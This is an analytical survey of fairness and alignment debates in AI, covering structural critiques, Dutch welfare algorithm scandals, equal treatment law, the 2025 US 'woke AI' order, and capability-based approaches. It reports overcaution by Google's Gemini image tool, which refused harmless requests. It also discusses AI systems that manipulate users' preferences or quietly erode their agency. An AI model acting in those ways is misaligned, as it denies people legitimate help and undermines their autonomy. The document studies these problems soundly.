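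The best-known statement of this view in language technology is *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), in which Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language-processing software. The papers were often vague or inconsistent about why bias mattered, and the measurements they proposed fitted poorly with the reasons they did give. Blodgett and colleagues point out that calling a system biased is already a moral judgement, so researchers should say which behaviour is harmful, to whom, and why.

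Blodgett and colleagues' main example is African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar. In 2019 two research teams found that software for detecting abusive language was more likely to flag tweets written in it. An engineer might call this a labelling error and pay for better labels. Blodgett and colleagues also want to know why people hear the dialect as rude or incorrect. American schools and employers have long treated it as bad English, and its speakers have had little say in that judgement.

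### Relational ethics

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane has given the structural view a philosophical basis. Birhane and Cummins (2019) sketched what they call relational ethics in *Algorithmic Injustices*, and Birhane (2021) developed it at length in *Algorithmic injustice*. Birhane criticises an ideal of knowledge, which she traces to Descartes and Newton, in which a detached observer describes a world of separate things with stable properties. She thinks data science inherited this ideal. A spreadsheet with one row per person and one column per attribute is a fair illustration of it.

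Her alternative draws partly on ubuntu, a sub-Saharan African philosophy that John Mbiti summed up as "I am because we are". It also draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who distinguishes between book knowledge and the wisdom people gain from experience. If people become who they are through their dealings with others, and never stop changing, a score that treats someone's risk as a fixed property misdescribes them. A bank or court that acts on the score also changes what that person can do next.

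Birhane concludes that design should start with the people a system is most likely to harm, since they are best placed to recognise the harm. She borrows the term "privilege hazard" from Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book *Data Feminism* (2020) to describe the difficulty privileged people have in noticing injustice to others. She also denies that bias is a deviation from one correct description of the world. Ideas of fairness change, so any definition a developer adopts has to stay open to revision. She says this is an objection to final answers, not relativism.

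Birhane and Cummins say technical solutions are necessary, but warn that these solutions can hide bias and make the problem seem solved.

### From unequal records to the question of whether to build

The structural argument starts with how institutions make records. They usually know most about the people who depend on them. A welfare claimant has to disclose her savings and who she lives with to get paid, but the welfare office doesn't require the same information from her landlord. Institutions also decide what counts as "fraud" or a "successful employee" before either becomes a column in a table. Hendawy (2025), in *The violence of the majority*, therefore treats who builds the indicators and metrics as a fundamental question. Leavy and colleagues go further and call curating training data a political act, because the curator chooses a view of the world for the system to perpetuate.

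*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes an imaginary bank whose algorithm is less likely to lend to members of an ethnic minority. The disparity disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority are less likely to repay because discrimination in schools, housing and work has left them worse off. This is historical bias, so the data contain no error for an engineer to correct. Yet each refusal widens the wealth gap, and the applicants' children will have fewer assets when they apply for loans. Structural critics regard this as the central case because the model passes on the injustice by predicting repayment accurately.

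A new label removed most of the measured bias in the American hospital algorithm, but the sociologist Ruha Benjamin wanted to change what such tools assess. *Precision justice* recounts her call for tools that evaluate "the production of risk by institutions" instead of the risk of individuals. A health system could, for example, search the same records for clinics where Black patients get less treatment than White patients with the same illness. Those clinics would get the bad score, and the public could hold them to account.

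A system that works equally well for every group can still be used unjustly. Face recognition that works badly on dark skin can be improved by training it on more photographs of dark-skinned people, but Benjamin asks what inclusion is worth to people in an unjust society if it also makes them easier to identify. In 2018 the Chinese company CloudWalk agreed to supply face recognition to Zimbabwe, and reporters said the deal would also give the company Zimbabwean faces to train on. Better accuracy would have helped an authoritarian government to track its opponents. *Not all biases are bad*, an article about radiology, likewise argues that an algorithm is unjust if its objective undermines equal respect among patients, whether or not it is biased in a technical sense.

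Birhane therefore asks what a tool is for, who benefits and who is harmed before she asks whether its data are representative. Sometimes she concludes that nobody should build it. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) proposes a ban on systems that infer inner traits, such as emotion or criminality, from a face or a way of walking. She calls them "Cheap AI" because they cost their makers little but do great harm to the people they judge. She even objects to suspending judgement until someone has tested each system's accuracy, because this treats a bigoted claim as a respectable hypothesis. That seems too strict, since some buyers will believe the sales pitch until a test shows that the product doesn't work.

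### Algorithmic coloniality

Other writers extend the argument to relations between countries. In 2000 the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano argued that colonial rankings of races, labour and knowledge had outlasted colonial rule, a persistence he called the coloniality of power. Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac applied the idea to AI in 2020. Zhang and Lu use it in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* to criticise the assumption that developers can align AI with human values by collecting and combining everyone's preferences.

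"Decolonial AI" describes three overlapping processes. In algorithmic oppression, automated decisions reinforce old hierarchies, as when arrest records determine where the police patrol. In algorithmic exploitation, value is extracted from badly paid work. For example, contractors in Kenya, some paid less than $2 an hour, read violent and abusive text so that chatbots could learn to avoid producing it. In algorithmic dispossession, knowledge loses its standing because it doesn't fit into a dataset or benchmark, as might happen to knowledge that a community passes on by word of mouth.

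Zhang and Lu also criticise some of their allies. A developer who gives "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" a single set of preferences treats a varied population as one type, much as colonial administrators did. A well-paid programmer and a content moderator in the same country may have very different dealings with AI. Zhang and Lu would give more say to the people most exposed to harm, whatever their nationality. Their paper presents no new data, and they see their proposal more as a critical lens than as a blueprint.

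### SyRI

Two Dutch cases let outsiders check the structural view against what officials did. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, allowed public bodies to combine their files and look for people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) lists 17 permitted categories of data. They covered work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and whether someone had to take a civic integration course, a duty that falls on immigrants.

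A group of agencies would ask the minister for a SyRI project. A foundation then replaced names and addresses with codes and checked the combined files against a risk model, a list of indicators chosen in advance. It decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which people to report as worth investigating. A report could stay on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned.

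The indicators were secret, but an earlier project gives an idea of the reasoning behind them. In 2005 officials compared water companies' consumption figures with what welfare recipients in 65 municipalities had said about their living situation. Very low consumption might suggest that a claimant really lived somewhere else.

The choice of place mattered as much as the choice of indicators. Between 2008 and 2014, officials used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 projects. Of the 21 they completed, 19 concentrated on particular neighbourhoods. The minister said these projects were also meant to improve living conditions and offer care to people who avoided it. Still, someone who committed the same fraud in a wealthy district was much less likely to be checked by the system.

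Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers took the state to court. In February 2020 the judges ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. They accepted that the state had a pressing need to fight fraud, which by its uncontested estimates cost hundreds of millions of euros. But they found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" because the risk model, its indicators and the data were all hidden. According to Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, there was also a substantial risk of discrimination by ethnicity and socio-economic status. The court did not establish that SyRI had discriminated, and doing so would have been hard without seeing the model.

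The claimants had described SyRI as a system of deep learning and data mining. The court thought the law allowed both, but accepted that the government was using neither. Officials had chosen the indicators and the neighbourhoods. As far as anyone could show, then, SyRI had not learned a bias from data.

The ruling gave structural critics only part of what they wanted. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* welcomes it as a pioneering example of resistance, but regrets that the judges accepted the need to detect fraud so readily. The judges found the safeguards inadequate, so a government could in principle pass a more open version of the law.

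### The childcare benefits scandal

The other Dutch case did involve a model that learned from data. Between 2005 and 2019 the tax administration falsely accused parents, many of them with foreign backgrounds, of cheating on childcare benefits. Estimates of their number range from about 26,000 to nearly 35,000.

The state paid the benefit in advance and checked the details later. Tax officials read the law as all or nothing. If a mother could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare bill, she might have to return the whole year's benefit, even if only a few hundred euros were in doubt. The debts often reached tens of thousands of euros. Families on low incomes received the largest benefits, so they faced the largest repayment demands. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

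From 2013, officials used a risk model to help decide whose claims to examine. The model was trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and it scored each new one. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims received no explanation of the score. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

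Staff also discriminated without using the model. After news reports in 2013 about Bulgarian gangs who had claimed Dutch benefits, politicians demanded a tougher approach. Special teams investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their clients. Staff sometimes selected applicants by nationality when they suspected organised fraud. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families who had used a single agency. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned a month later.

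The learned model therefore partly explains who came under suspicion, but explains little of what happened to them afterwards. If engineers had removed citizenship from its inputs and equalised its errors across groups, the ruinous debts would have been spread more evenly, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have owed a year's benefit. With a proportionate repayment rule, the same biased model would have left most of these families with some worry and a small bill. This is good evidence for the structural claim that how a system is used can matter more than its error rates. Technical checks would still have been worthwhile, because an ordinary audit could have found the citizenship input years earlier.

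The colonial explanation fits less well. Zhang and Lu say many of the families had dual citizenship linked to former Dutch colonies. Some had roots in Suriname or the Caribbean, but others had roots in Turkey or Morocco, which the Dutch never ruled. The model's citizenship input separated Dutch citizens from everyone else, so it would not have singled out a Surinamese family with Dutch passports.

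### Objections and replies

Critics of the structural view can complain that no result would count against it. If a fraud model flags many migrants, the view's supporters can say it is over-policing them. If it flags few, they can say the state may be neglecting migrants who need help, and if it flags every group equally, they can say the equal rates hide an unjust purpose. Part of the answer is that the view makes moral claims as well as factual ones. No experiment could refute the claim that an accurate model can be unjust, just as none could prove that equal false positive rates are fair.

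However, the factual claims can be wrong. D'Ignazio and Klein call fixing a dataset "a tiny technological Band-Aid for a much larger problem", which suggests that such fixes change little for the people affected. But the change is large for a patient who would have got a nurse because of the hospital algorithm's new label, even if the wider health system stayed as unequal as before.

In *Against Relationality*, St Johns criticises the weight that Birhane gives to lived experience. St Johns argues that lived experience has no fixed politics, citing Ernst Jünger, a German writer hostile to democracy who based a book on his inner experience of the First World War. Personal experience also can't reveal a pattern across a population. Nobody could establish without statistics that Black women in the United States have the highest rate of pregnancy complications, and a community that refuses to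 let anyone collect data may find it harder to prove what is happening to it.

This is a fair warning, though Birhane is less hostile to numbers than it implies. She cites measured error rates, including those from a study of software that was worse at detecting pedestrians with dark skin, and says that work on datasets can be part of the remedy. She also admits that some harms may be invisible to designers and communities alike, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that those who suffer a harm have the authority to recognise it. She doesn't explain how a developer should choose when those people disagree, as welfare recipients might about fraud checks.

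Engineers object that the critique doesn't tell them what to do. Birhane acknowledges that she offers no list of solutions, but replies that a field that listens to criticism only when it comes with a solution will never examine its own assumptions. Blodgett and colleagues offer more specific guidance, asking developers to consider whose way of speaking a system treats as correct, what the people labelling the data assumed, and whether anyone should build the system at all. Critical work has also led to action. Birhane and Vinay Prabhu's audit of image datasets found offensive labels in 80 Million Tiny Images, a widely used collection, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew it in 2020.

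Refusing to build a model also has drawbacks. Amsterdam dropped its model and went back to caseworkers with biases of their own, and in the childcare scandal people did a great deal of harm before any model was used. Structural critics answer that a government has more than these two options. It could make the penalties proportionate, carry out fewer checks, or take up de Zwart's suggestion for Amsterdam. But an engineer in a welfare office can seldom change the penalties. If the checks go ahead anyway, she still needs to know whether using the model or relying on caseworkers would lead to fewer false accusations, and the structural critique doesn't help her find out.

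People also disagree about whose idea of justice should prevail. The subtitle of *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* opposes "imposing egalitarian accounts of algorithmic bias", and the imaginary bank shows why people might resist them. Some would say the bank should help to undo past discrimination. Others would say its job is to judge who can repay, and that a loan someone can't afford doesn't help them. Structural critics reply that the bank's present policy is a moral choice too. *Five views on the foundations of data science*, which draws on Birhane, makes the same point about developers, whose work reflects values whether they simply model the patterns in the data or try to remove bias. That is right, but it gives developers no special authority to choose for everyone else. If banks ought to make up for discrimination in schools and housing, a legislature has more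 right to require it than the person who curates the training data.

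## The view that models should treat individuals alike and not favour any group

Many people think nobody, whether a developer or a legislature, should adjust decisions by group, even to make up for past discrimination. They want a model to judge each person on their own record, so that changing only an applicant's race or sex never changes the result. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, calls this individual fairness and contrasts it with group fairness, which sometimes treats people differently to bring groups' results closer together.

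Suppose a university sets a lower cut-off for applicants from a disadvantaged group. An applicant from another group who just misses the higher cut-off hasn't discriminated against anyone, and may be poor herself. The person admitted in her place may be a surgeon's daughter who has faced little discrimination. The policy doesn't account for these differences, because it applies the same cut-off to every member of a group.

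Treating individuals alike also protects members of marginalised groups. A lender that knew one ethnic group defaulted more often could charge everyone in that group more, and its forecasts might be accurate. The principle forbids this, because a reliable borrower shouldn't be charged more for other people's defaults. It would also have ruled out using citizenship in the Dutch childcare model.

A gap between groups doesn't prove discrimination, either. The American economist Thomas Sowell has argued this for decades, using age as one example. The typical Japanese American is more than 20 years older than the typical Mexican American, so one would expect more Japanese Americans in senior jobs even if no employer had ever discriminated. A developer who tuned a promotion model until both groups did equally well would be penalising people for their experience. But age doesn't explain why recruiters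 failed to treat applicants equally in the experiment where Emily got more callbacks than Lakisha with the same application.

Someone also has to choose what result a tuned model should produce. A hiring model could aim to match the mix of applicants, the population of the city, or an even split, and each target has its political supporters. A developer who builds strong opinions into a model affects everyone it assesses, at every firm that buys it, while a recruiter with the same opinions affects a few hundred people. Few of the people the model assesses will ever know that it reflects the developer's opinions.

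### Classifying people and keeping them down

In *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, Balkin and Siegel (2003) present a choice between two principles. Anticlassification holds that it is wrong to sort people by race or sex, no matter who benefits. Antisubordination holds that it is wrong to help keep a group at the bottom of society, with or without such sorting.

Segregated schools violated both principles, so the Supreme Court didn't have to choose between them when it ruled against segregation in 1954. Other cases force a choice. A scholarship for Black students classifies people by race, but its defenders would deny that it subordinates anyone. The literacy tests that Southern states once gave to voters didn't mention race, yet they kept many Black citizens from voting. US law has a separate doctrine, disparate impact, for neutral rules with unequal effects. The American hospital algorithm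 also ignored race, so it satisfied anticlassification while giving healthier White patients priority over sicker Black ones.

The US Supreme Court now leans towards anticlassification. In 2023 it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, declaring that "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Two years later, it decided *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, brought by Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who said her employer had favoured gay colleagues. Lower courts had required extra evidence from her because she belonged to a majority group, and the justices unanimously rejected that requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote the opinion, although she had dissented in the North Carolina case. Judges who disagree about helping disadvantaged groups can evidently agree that everyone should have the same protection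 against discrimination.

Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, found that the justices who held the deciding votes also worried about social division, which led them to uphold some race-conscious measures and restrict others. A hidden adjustment in a popular AI product could be very divisive.

### Google's image generator

In February 2024 Google let users of its chatbot, Gemini, create pictures of people. The results included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that the tool also seemed to refuse to show white people. Google switched off the feature after about three weeks.

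Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to depict any group. Google began restoring the feature in August 2024, with a newer image model.

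The incident involved only generated images, so it is weak evidence about decisions such as hiring. It is better evidence that a company can quietly change how a model depicts groups, and get it badly wrong.

The refusals violated equal treatment, because the tool should respond the same way to a request for a white family as to one for a Black family. The pictures of Vikings were inaccurate. But neither equal treatment nor accuracy determines what the tool should draw when someone asks for "a doctor". It could copy the proportions in its training pictures, match the doctors in the user's country, or match the world's population, and some people will call it biased whichever option Google chooses.

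### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against what he called "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The first example in the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders.

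The order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies may buy only models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

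The neutrality rule bars developers from intentionally putting partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A company could apparently keep a policy of varying the race of doctors in stories, as long as it published the policy. The rule is therefore largely a disclosure rule, which is a reasonable answer to the worry about hidden politics.

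The order's definition of DEI is harder to defend as neutral. It includes discrimination by race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A chatbot that accurately described the research on Emily and Lakisha might satisfy the order's first principle but seem to violate its second. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has published criticism that Trump's orders themselves politicise AI. It contrasts them with Joe Biden's earlier order, which warned that irresponsible use of AI had made inequities worse.

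*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to apply the order. They must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It covers image generators only "where practicable", even though the order's first example involves one. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

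Some of the contract language has since become milder. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the government. An early draft of its standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), prohibited contractors from intentionally encoding partisan judgements and left out the exception for disclosed ones. Companies objected. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a trade group's warning that contractors generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality" when they don't control the model.

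The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It drops the ban and most mentions of unbiased AI principles, and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factual questions accurately (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The law firm Wiley expects a formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

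The Pentagon has been firmer. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplies contract templates that buyers can adapt. The order therefore still stands, but what a vendor has to promise varies by agency.

### Why deleting the group label is not enough

A firm that wants to treat applicants alike might delete the column for group before it trains a hiring model. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B are all equally good at the job. Past managers approved 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and the model is trained to predict their decisions. Its inputs don't include an applicant's group, but they do include whether the applicant's postcode is in the north or south of the city.

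| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 800 | 200 |
| Applicants from group B | 200 | 800 |
| Approved by past managers | 460 | 340 |
| Score the model learns to give | 46% | 34% |

The managers ignored postcodes and, within each group, approved northerners and southerners at the same rate. Postcode still predicts their decisions because it predicts group. The average score is 43.6% for group A and 36.4% for group B, so a gap of 7.2 points remains.

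Suppose the model also knows which of two schools each applicant attended and which of two dialects they speak. School and dialect each split the groups 80 to 20, as postcode does, and within each group the three are unrelated.

| What the model knows | Gap between the groups' average scores |
|---|---|
| None of these | 0 points |
| Postcode | 7.2 points |
| Postcode and school | 10.6 points |
| Postcode, school and dialect | 13.2 points |
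| Group | 20 points |

A real application contains many more clues than this. A small gap in scores can also become a large gap in decisions. If the firm has 800 interviews to offer and the model uses only postcodes, all of them go to northerners. On average, group A would get 640 and group B 160, whereas the prejudiced managers approved 500 and 300. A real model would also use skills and experience, which would usually reduce the effect.

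The firm could also delete the other clues, but removing an applicant's school may discard information about useful things they learned there. Dialect can't be deleted like a column in a table, because it runs through every sentence of an interview.

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed another method in 2011. The firm includes group membership when it trains the model, which then attributes the whole gap to group and none of it to postcode. When the firm scores new applicants, it enters the same average group value for all of them. In the example, everyone gets 40%. The method works only if the firm collects the group label it meant to delete. Like reweighting the training data, it misjudges both groups if the gap reflects a real difference.

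### Where masking helps

Masking, the practice of hiding group membership from whoever decides, can still do some good. In the example, it reduced the gap from 20 points to 7.2 when postcode was the only clue left, and it would have removed the gap if no clues had remained. American orchestras came close to removing all clues in the 1970s and 1980s, when many began to hold auditions behind a screen. Researchers still argue about how much the screens helped women, but the idea was reasonable because the sound of a violin reveals little about who is playing it. An employer could similarly give a model only the answers to a multiple-choice test of job skills.

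Results with language models vary. Rozado found that deleting an ethnicity field removed a very small gap, but deleting a gender field left most of a larger gap, probably because the names remained. He advises masking names too where feasible and continuing to check results by group. This seems sensible, although someone must then hold the group data and keep it from the model.

Masking can also be unfair to individuals. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overestimates women's risk of reoffending. A judge who relies on the score may jail a woman because of how men behave, which the equal-treatment principle was supposed to prevent.

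### Unequal starting points

Even perfect masking of group membership leaves the rest of a person's record unchanged. Suppose two people apply for a physics degree. One went to a school with a good laboratory and scored 85 in the entrance exam. The other had no physics teacher for a year and scored 80. A model that considers only exam scores applies the same rule to both and picks the first. If one group more often attends schools without physics teachers, that rule passes the disadvantage on, much as the imaginary bank's loan decisions did.

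Sotomayor made a constitutional argument of this kind in her dissent from the 2023 ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*. She wrote that race-conscious means can enforce the guarantee of racial equality in a society that "is not, and has never been, colorblind".

Supporters of equal treatment can answer that the model should take account of the missing teacher, not the applicant's race. This would help a poor White student at the same school, and wouldn't help a rich Black student at a private one. The Court's majority left some room for this approach by allowing universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their own lives. This is a good answer when there is a record of the hardship, but a weaker one when there isn't. Lakisha doesn't know how many callbacks she has lost because of her name, so she can't mention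 them in her application.

The two sides also disagree about which applicants are alike. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues expressed individual fairness as a formula:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M(x) and M(y) are the chances the model gives them of each possible decision. D measures how much those chances differ, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. The more alike two people are, the more alike their chances must be.

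The formula doesn't define d. If d compares exam scores, the physics applicants are five points apart. If it measures what each achieved relative to the teaching they had, they may be level, or the second applicant may be ahead. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might provide d, but either would have to make the kind of political choice that supporters of equal treatment wanted to keep out of the model.

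## The view that AI should be judged by whether it expands human agency

Suppose the university turns down both physics applicants. It has treated them alike, but the one from the well-equipped school probably has other offers, while the other may have lost her only chance to study physics. Some philosophers and economists think this difference matters more than how the model compared the two. They judge an AI system by what people can do and become once it is in use, and they care most about people who already had few options.

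### Capabilities

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen set out the basis of this view in a 1979 lecture, "Equality of What?". Economists usually judged how well people were doing by their income or their satisfaction, and Sen thought both could mislead. A wheelchair user may have to spend part of her income on ramps and taxis, so she can do less with the same income than a neighbour who walks. Satisfaction can mislead because people get used to hardship.

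Sen proposed looking at functionings, which are things a person does or is, such as being well fed, having a job or taking part in local politics. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. In Sen's example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could eat.

Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities for every society, preferring to leave the choice to public debate. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum published a list of ten: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, "senses, imagination and thought", emotions, practical reason, affiliation, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. She argues that governments owe everyone a minimum level of each, but that people can decide for themselves whether to use these capabilities. For example, a state has to let its citizens vote but needn't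 make them.

### A formal version for AI

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put this approach into notation for AI developers. They describe a person by the resources x she can get hold of, her own characteristics c, and the conditions s of the society she lives in. A function f stands for one way of using the resources. What she achieves is

b = f(x; s, c)

where b is a list of functionings. Take an older woman who wants to read more. Her resources include the books in the local library, and her characteristics include her eyesight and literacy. Her social conditions include the bus service and whether people disapprove of women travelling alone. When she makes her decision she can choose x and f, but she can't choose c or s.

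Adding s to Sen's notation lets developers see that norms and institutions limit what their product can do. For example, an app that recommends library books is of little use to a woman who can't get to the library.

London and Heidari then define three sets of possible lives.

| Set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Freedom, Q | Every b she could reach by choosing different resources and ways of using them |
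| Real freedom, Q* | The members of Q that keep her above a minimum on every basic capability |
| Best available lives, M | The members of Q that no other member beats by her own considered values |

M can have several members, because she may have no single scale on which to compare her career with her family life.

They argue that an AI system may affect her only if it leaves at least one life in Q* and, for every life in M, leaves her able to reach a life she values at least as much.

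They also separate trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A smart speaker that saves her from reaching for her phone adds something to Q, but it probably doesn't help her live the life she wants. A system that helps her plan meals and shop as her memory starts to fail might let her keep living independently.

The two conditions protect deprived people less well than they seem to. Suppose a careers site stops showing engineering jobs to a woman who gave up on engineering years ago. She can still live above the minimum, so Q* isn't empty. Engineering isn't part of any life she now values most, so M is intact. The site has taken away an option without violating either condition. London and Heidari call the conditions necessary but not sufficient, so they needn't approve of the site. But their model treats a person's values as fixed, so it can't represent how she came to give up.

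### Learning to want less

This woman has an adaptive preference. One of Sen's examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, and Sen thought they reported less illness because they had learned to expect little, not because they were healthier.

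Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applied this argument to AI. Many researchers hoped that a system could infer people's preferences from their behaviour and help satisfy them. Gabriel, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, replied that people with few opportunities may want less because they mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more. An AI that responds to their preferences could act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination".

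For example, suppose 40 of the 100 women in a village would train as electricians if they thought anyone would hire them. They don't think so, and only five ask a careers chatbot about electrical work. A chatbot that answers every question well may satisfy all 100 women while helping only those five to become electricians. If the next version is trained on these conversations, it may estimate that 5% of women are interested in electrical work and stop suggesting it to the rest.

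Gabriel considers what else an AI could follow. It could act on the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed, but well-informed people can still want to harm themselves or others. It could serve people's objective interests, and Gabriel cites capabilities as a measure of these that has won some agreement across cultures. But knowing people's interests doesn't settle whose should come first when they conflict. Gabriel concludes that AI should follow principles, and that people who disagree about morality need a fair way to choose those principles.

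People can make modest requests without having lowered their hopes. The philosopher Serene Khader has argued that many deprived women bargain sensibly when their options are bad. A woman might ask for a small loan because her husband would take a large one from her. A bank account in her own name would help her more than a chatbot that tried to raise her ambitions.

### Looking behind what people ask for

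A record of someone's choices usually leaves out the reasons for them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a person who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something and separate lasting values from addictions and fads. They say this work is still mostly theoretical.

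AI can also change what people want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls alignment based purely on preferences "structurally inadequate", partly because preferences are unstable. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an AI delegate that pursues a person's stated goal while making her less and less able to revise it.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want to govern this influence. They divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values, and say that people form all of these partly through experience. They argue that an AI should try to improve a person's well-being within five limits. It should avoid setting her wants against her deeper commitments and act in ways she will endorse when she looks back. It should not change her preferences too much or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure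 what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on total influence can be written as

Σ d(θₜ with the AI, θₜ under the baseline) ≤ B

where θₜ stands for her expected preferences at time t, d measures how far apart two sets of preferences are, and B is the most influence the designers allow. The baseline might be no AI at all or, in a school, a human tutor.

If the baseline is no AI, this limit would protect the village women's low expectations from change. Kanwal and Tran admit that such a baseline is insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and that an AI may then have to intervene. They leave open which changes count as improvements.

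Their rule about factual beliefs seems more useful here. If local firms have started hiring women as electricians, a chatbot can say so without a theory of what women should want. But if the firms still refuse, accurate information will only confirm that the women's low expectations were right.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that AI should follow people's aspirations instead of the preferences their behaviour reveals. Kazeev and Phan want every system to be as competent as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and to adapt to local values only within those bounds. One of their examples is *wasta*, the use of personal connections. In a survey they cite, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job this way was common. Kazeev and Phan call using *wasta* a rational response to bad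 institutions, but argue that an AI that helped people use it would keep those institutions going.

This is a good reason not to copy whatever a population does, but it doesn't solve the problem of adaptive preferences, because Kazeev and Phan judge competence by the user's own goal. If a woman has given up on engineering and asks for help finding cleaning work, she will get competent, accurate, honest and lawful help with that.

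Lawfulness can also hurt marginalised groups. Kazeev and Phan cite a count of 67 countries that criminalise same-sex sexual activity. They use "lawfulness" to mean predictable rules that bind everyone and don't require obedience to every statute, but a discriminatory law can still be predictable.

### Giving agency its own term

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, had already argued that AI should protect agency separately from what people intend. They say most safety research treats human intent as if it came from inside a person and the AI only had to serve it. But people form intentions in response to the world around them, which increasingly includes AI. A system that tries to satisfy people's intentions can therefore succeed either by giving them what they want or by changing what they want to something easier to provide.

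Mitelut and colleagues review psychological research in which people's feeling of control did not match their actual control. They conclude that an AI could leave people feeling in charge while reducing their power to affect what happens.

They define agency as the future availability of options that lead to well-being, a definition they call broadly consistent with Sen's and Nussbaum's work. Let f(g) be the value to a person of a goal g, including how able she is to achieve it. Her agency is the sum of f(g) over all her goals. The AI should then choose the action a that maximises

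(expected human approval of a, given the person's intent) + K(a)

where K scores what the action does to agency. If K were a simple sum, a large gain on one goal could excuse the complete loss of another. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the new value of any goal that has shrunk by a penalty weight ζ.

As written, the penalty fails when an action destroys a goal completely. Suppose someone has two goals worth 10 points each, and an action raises one to 25 and destroys the other. Doing nothing scores 20, while the action scores 25 + ζ × 0 = 25 whatever ζ is, because the weight applies only to what is left of a goal. Subtracting a penalty for every point lost would work better. At two points for each point lost, the action would score 25 − 20 = 5, and the AI would leave both goals alone.

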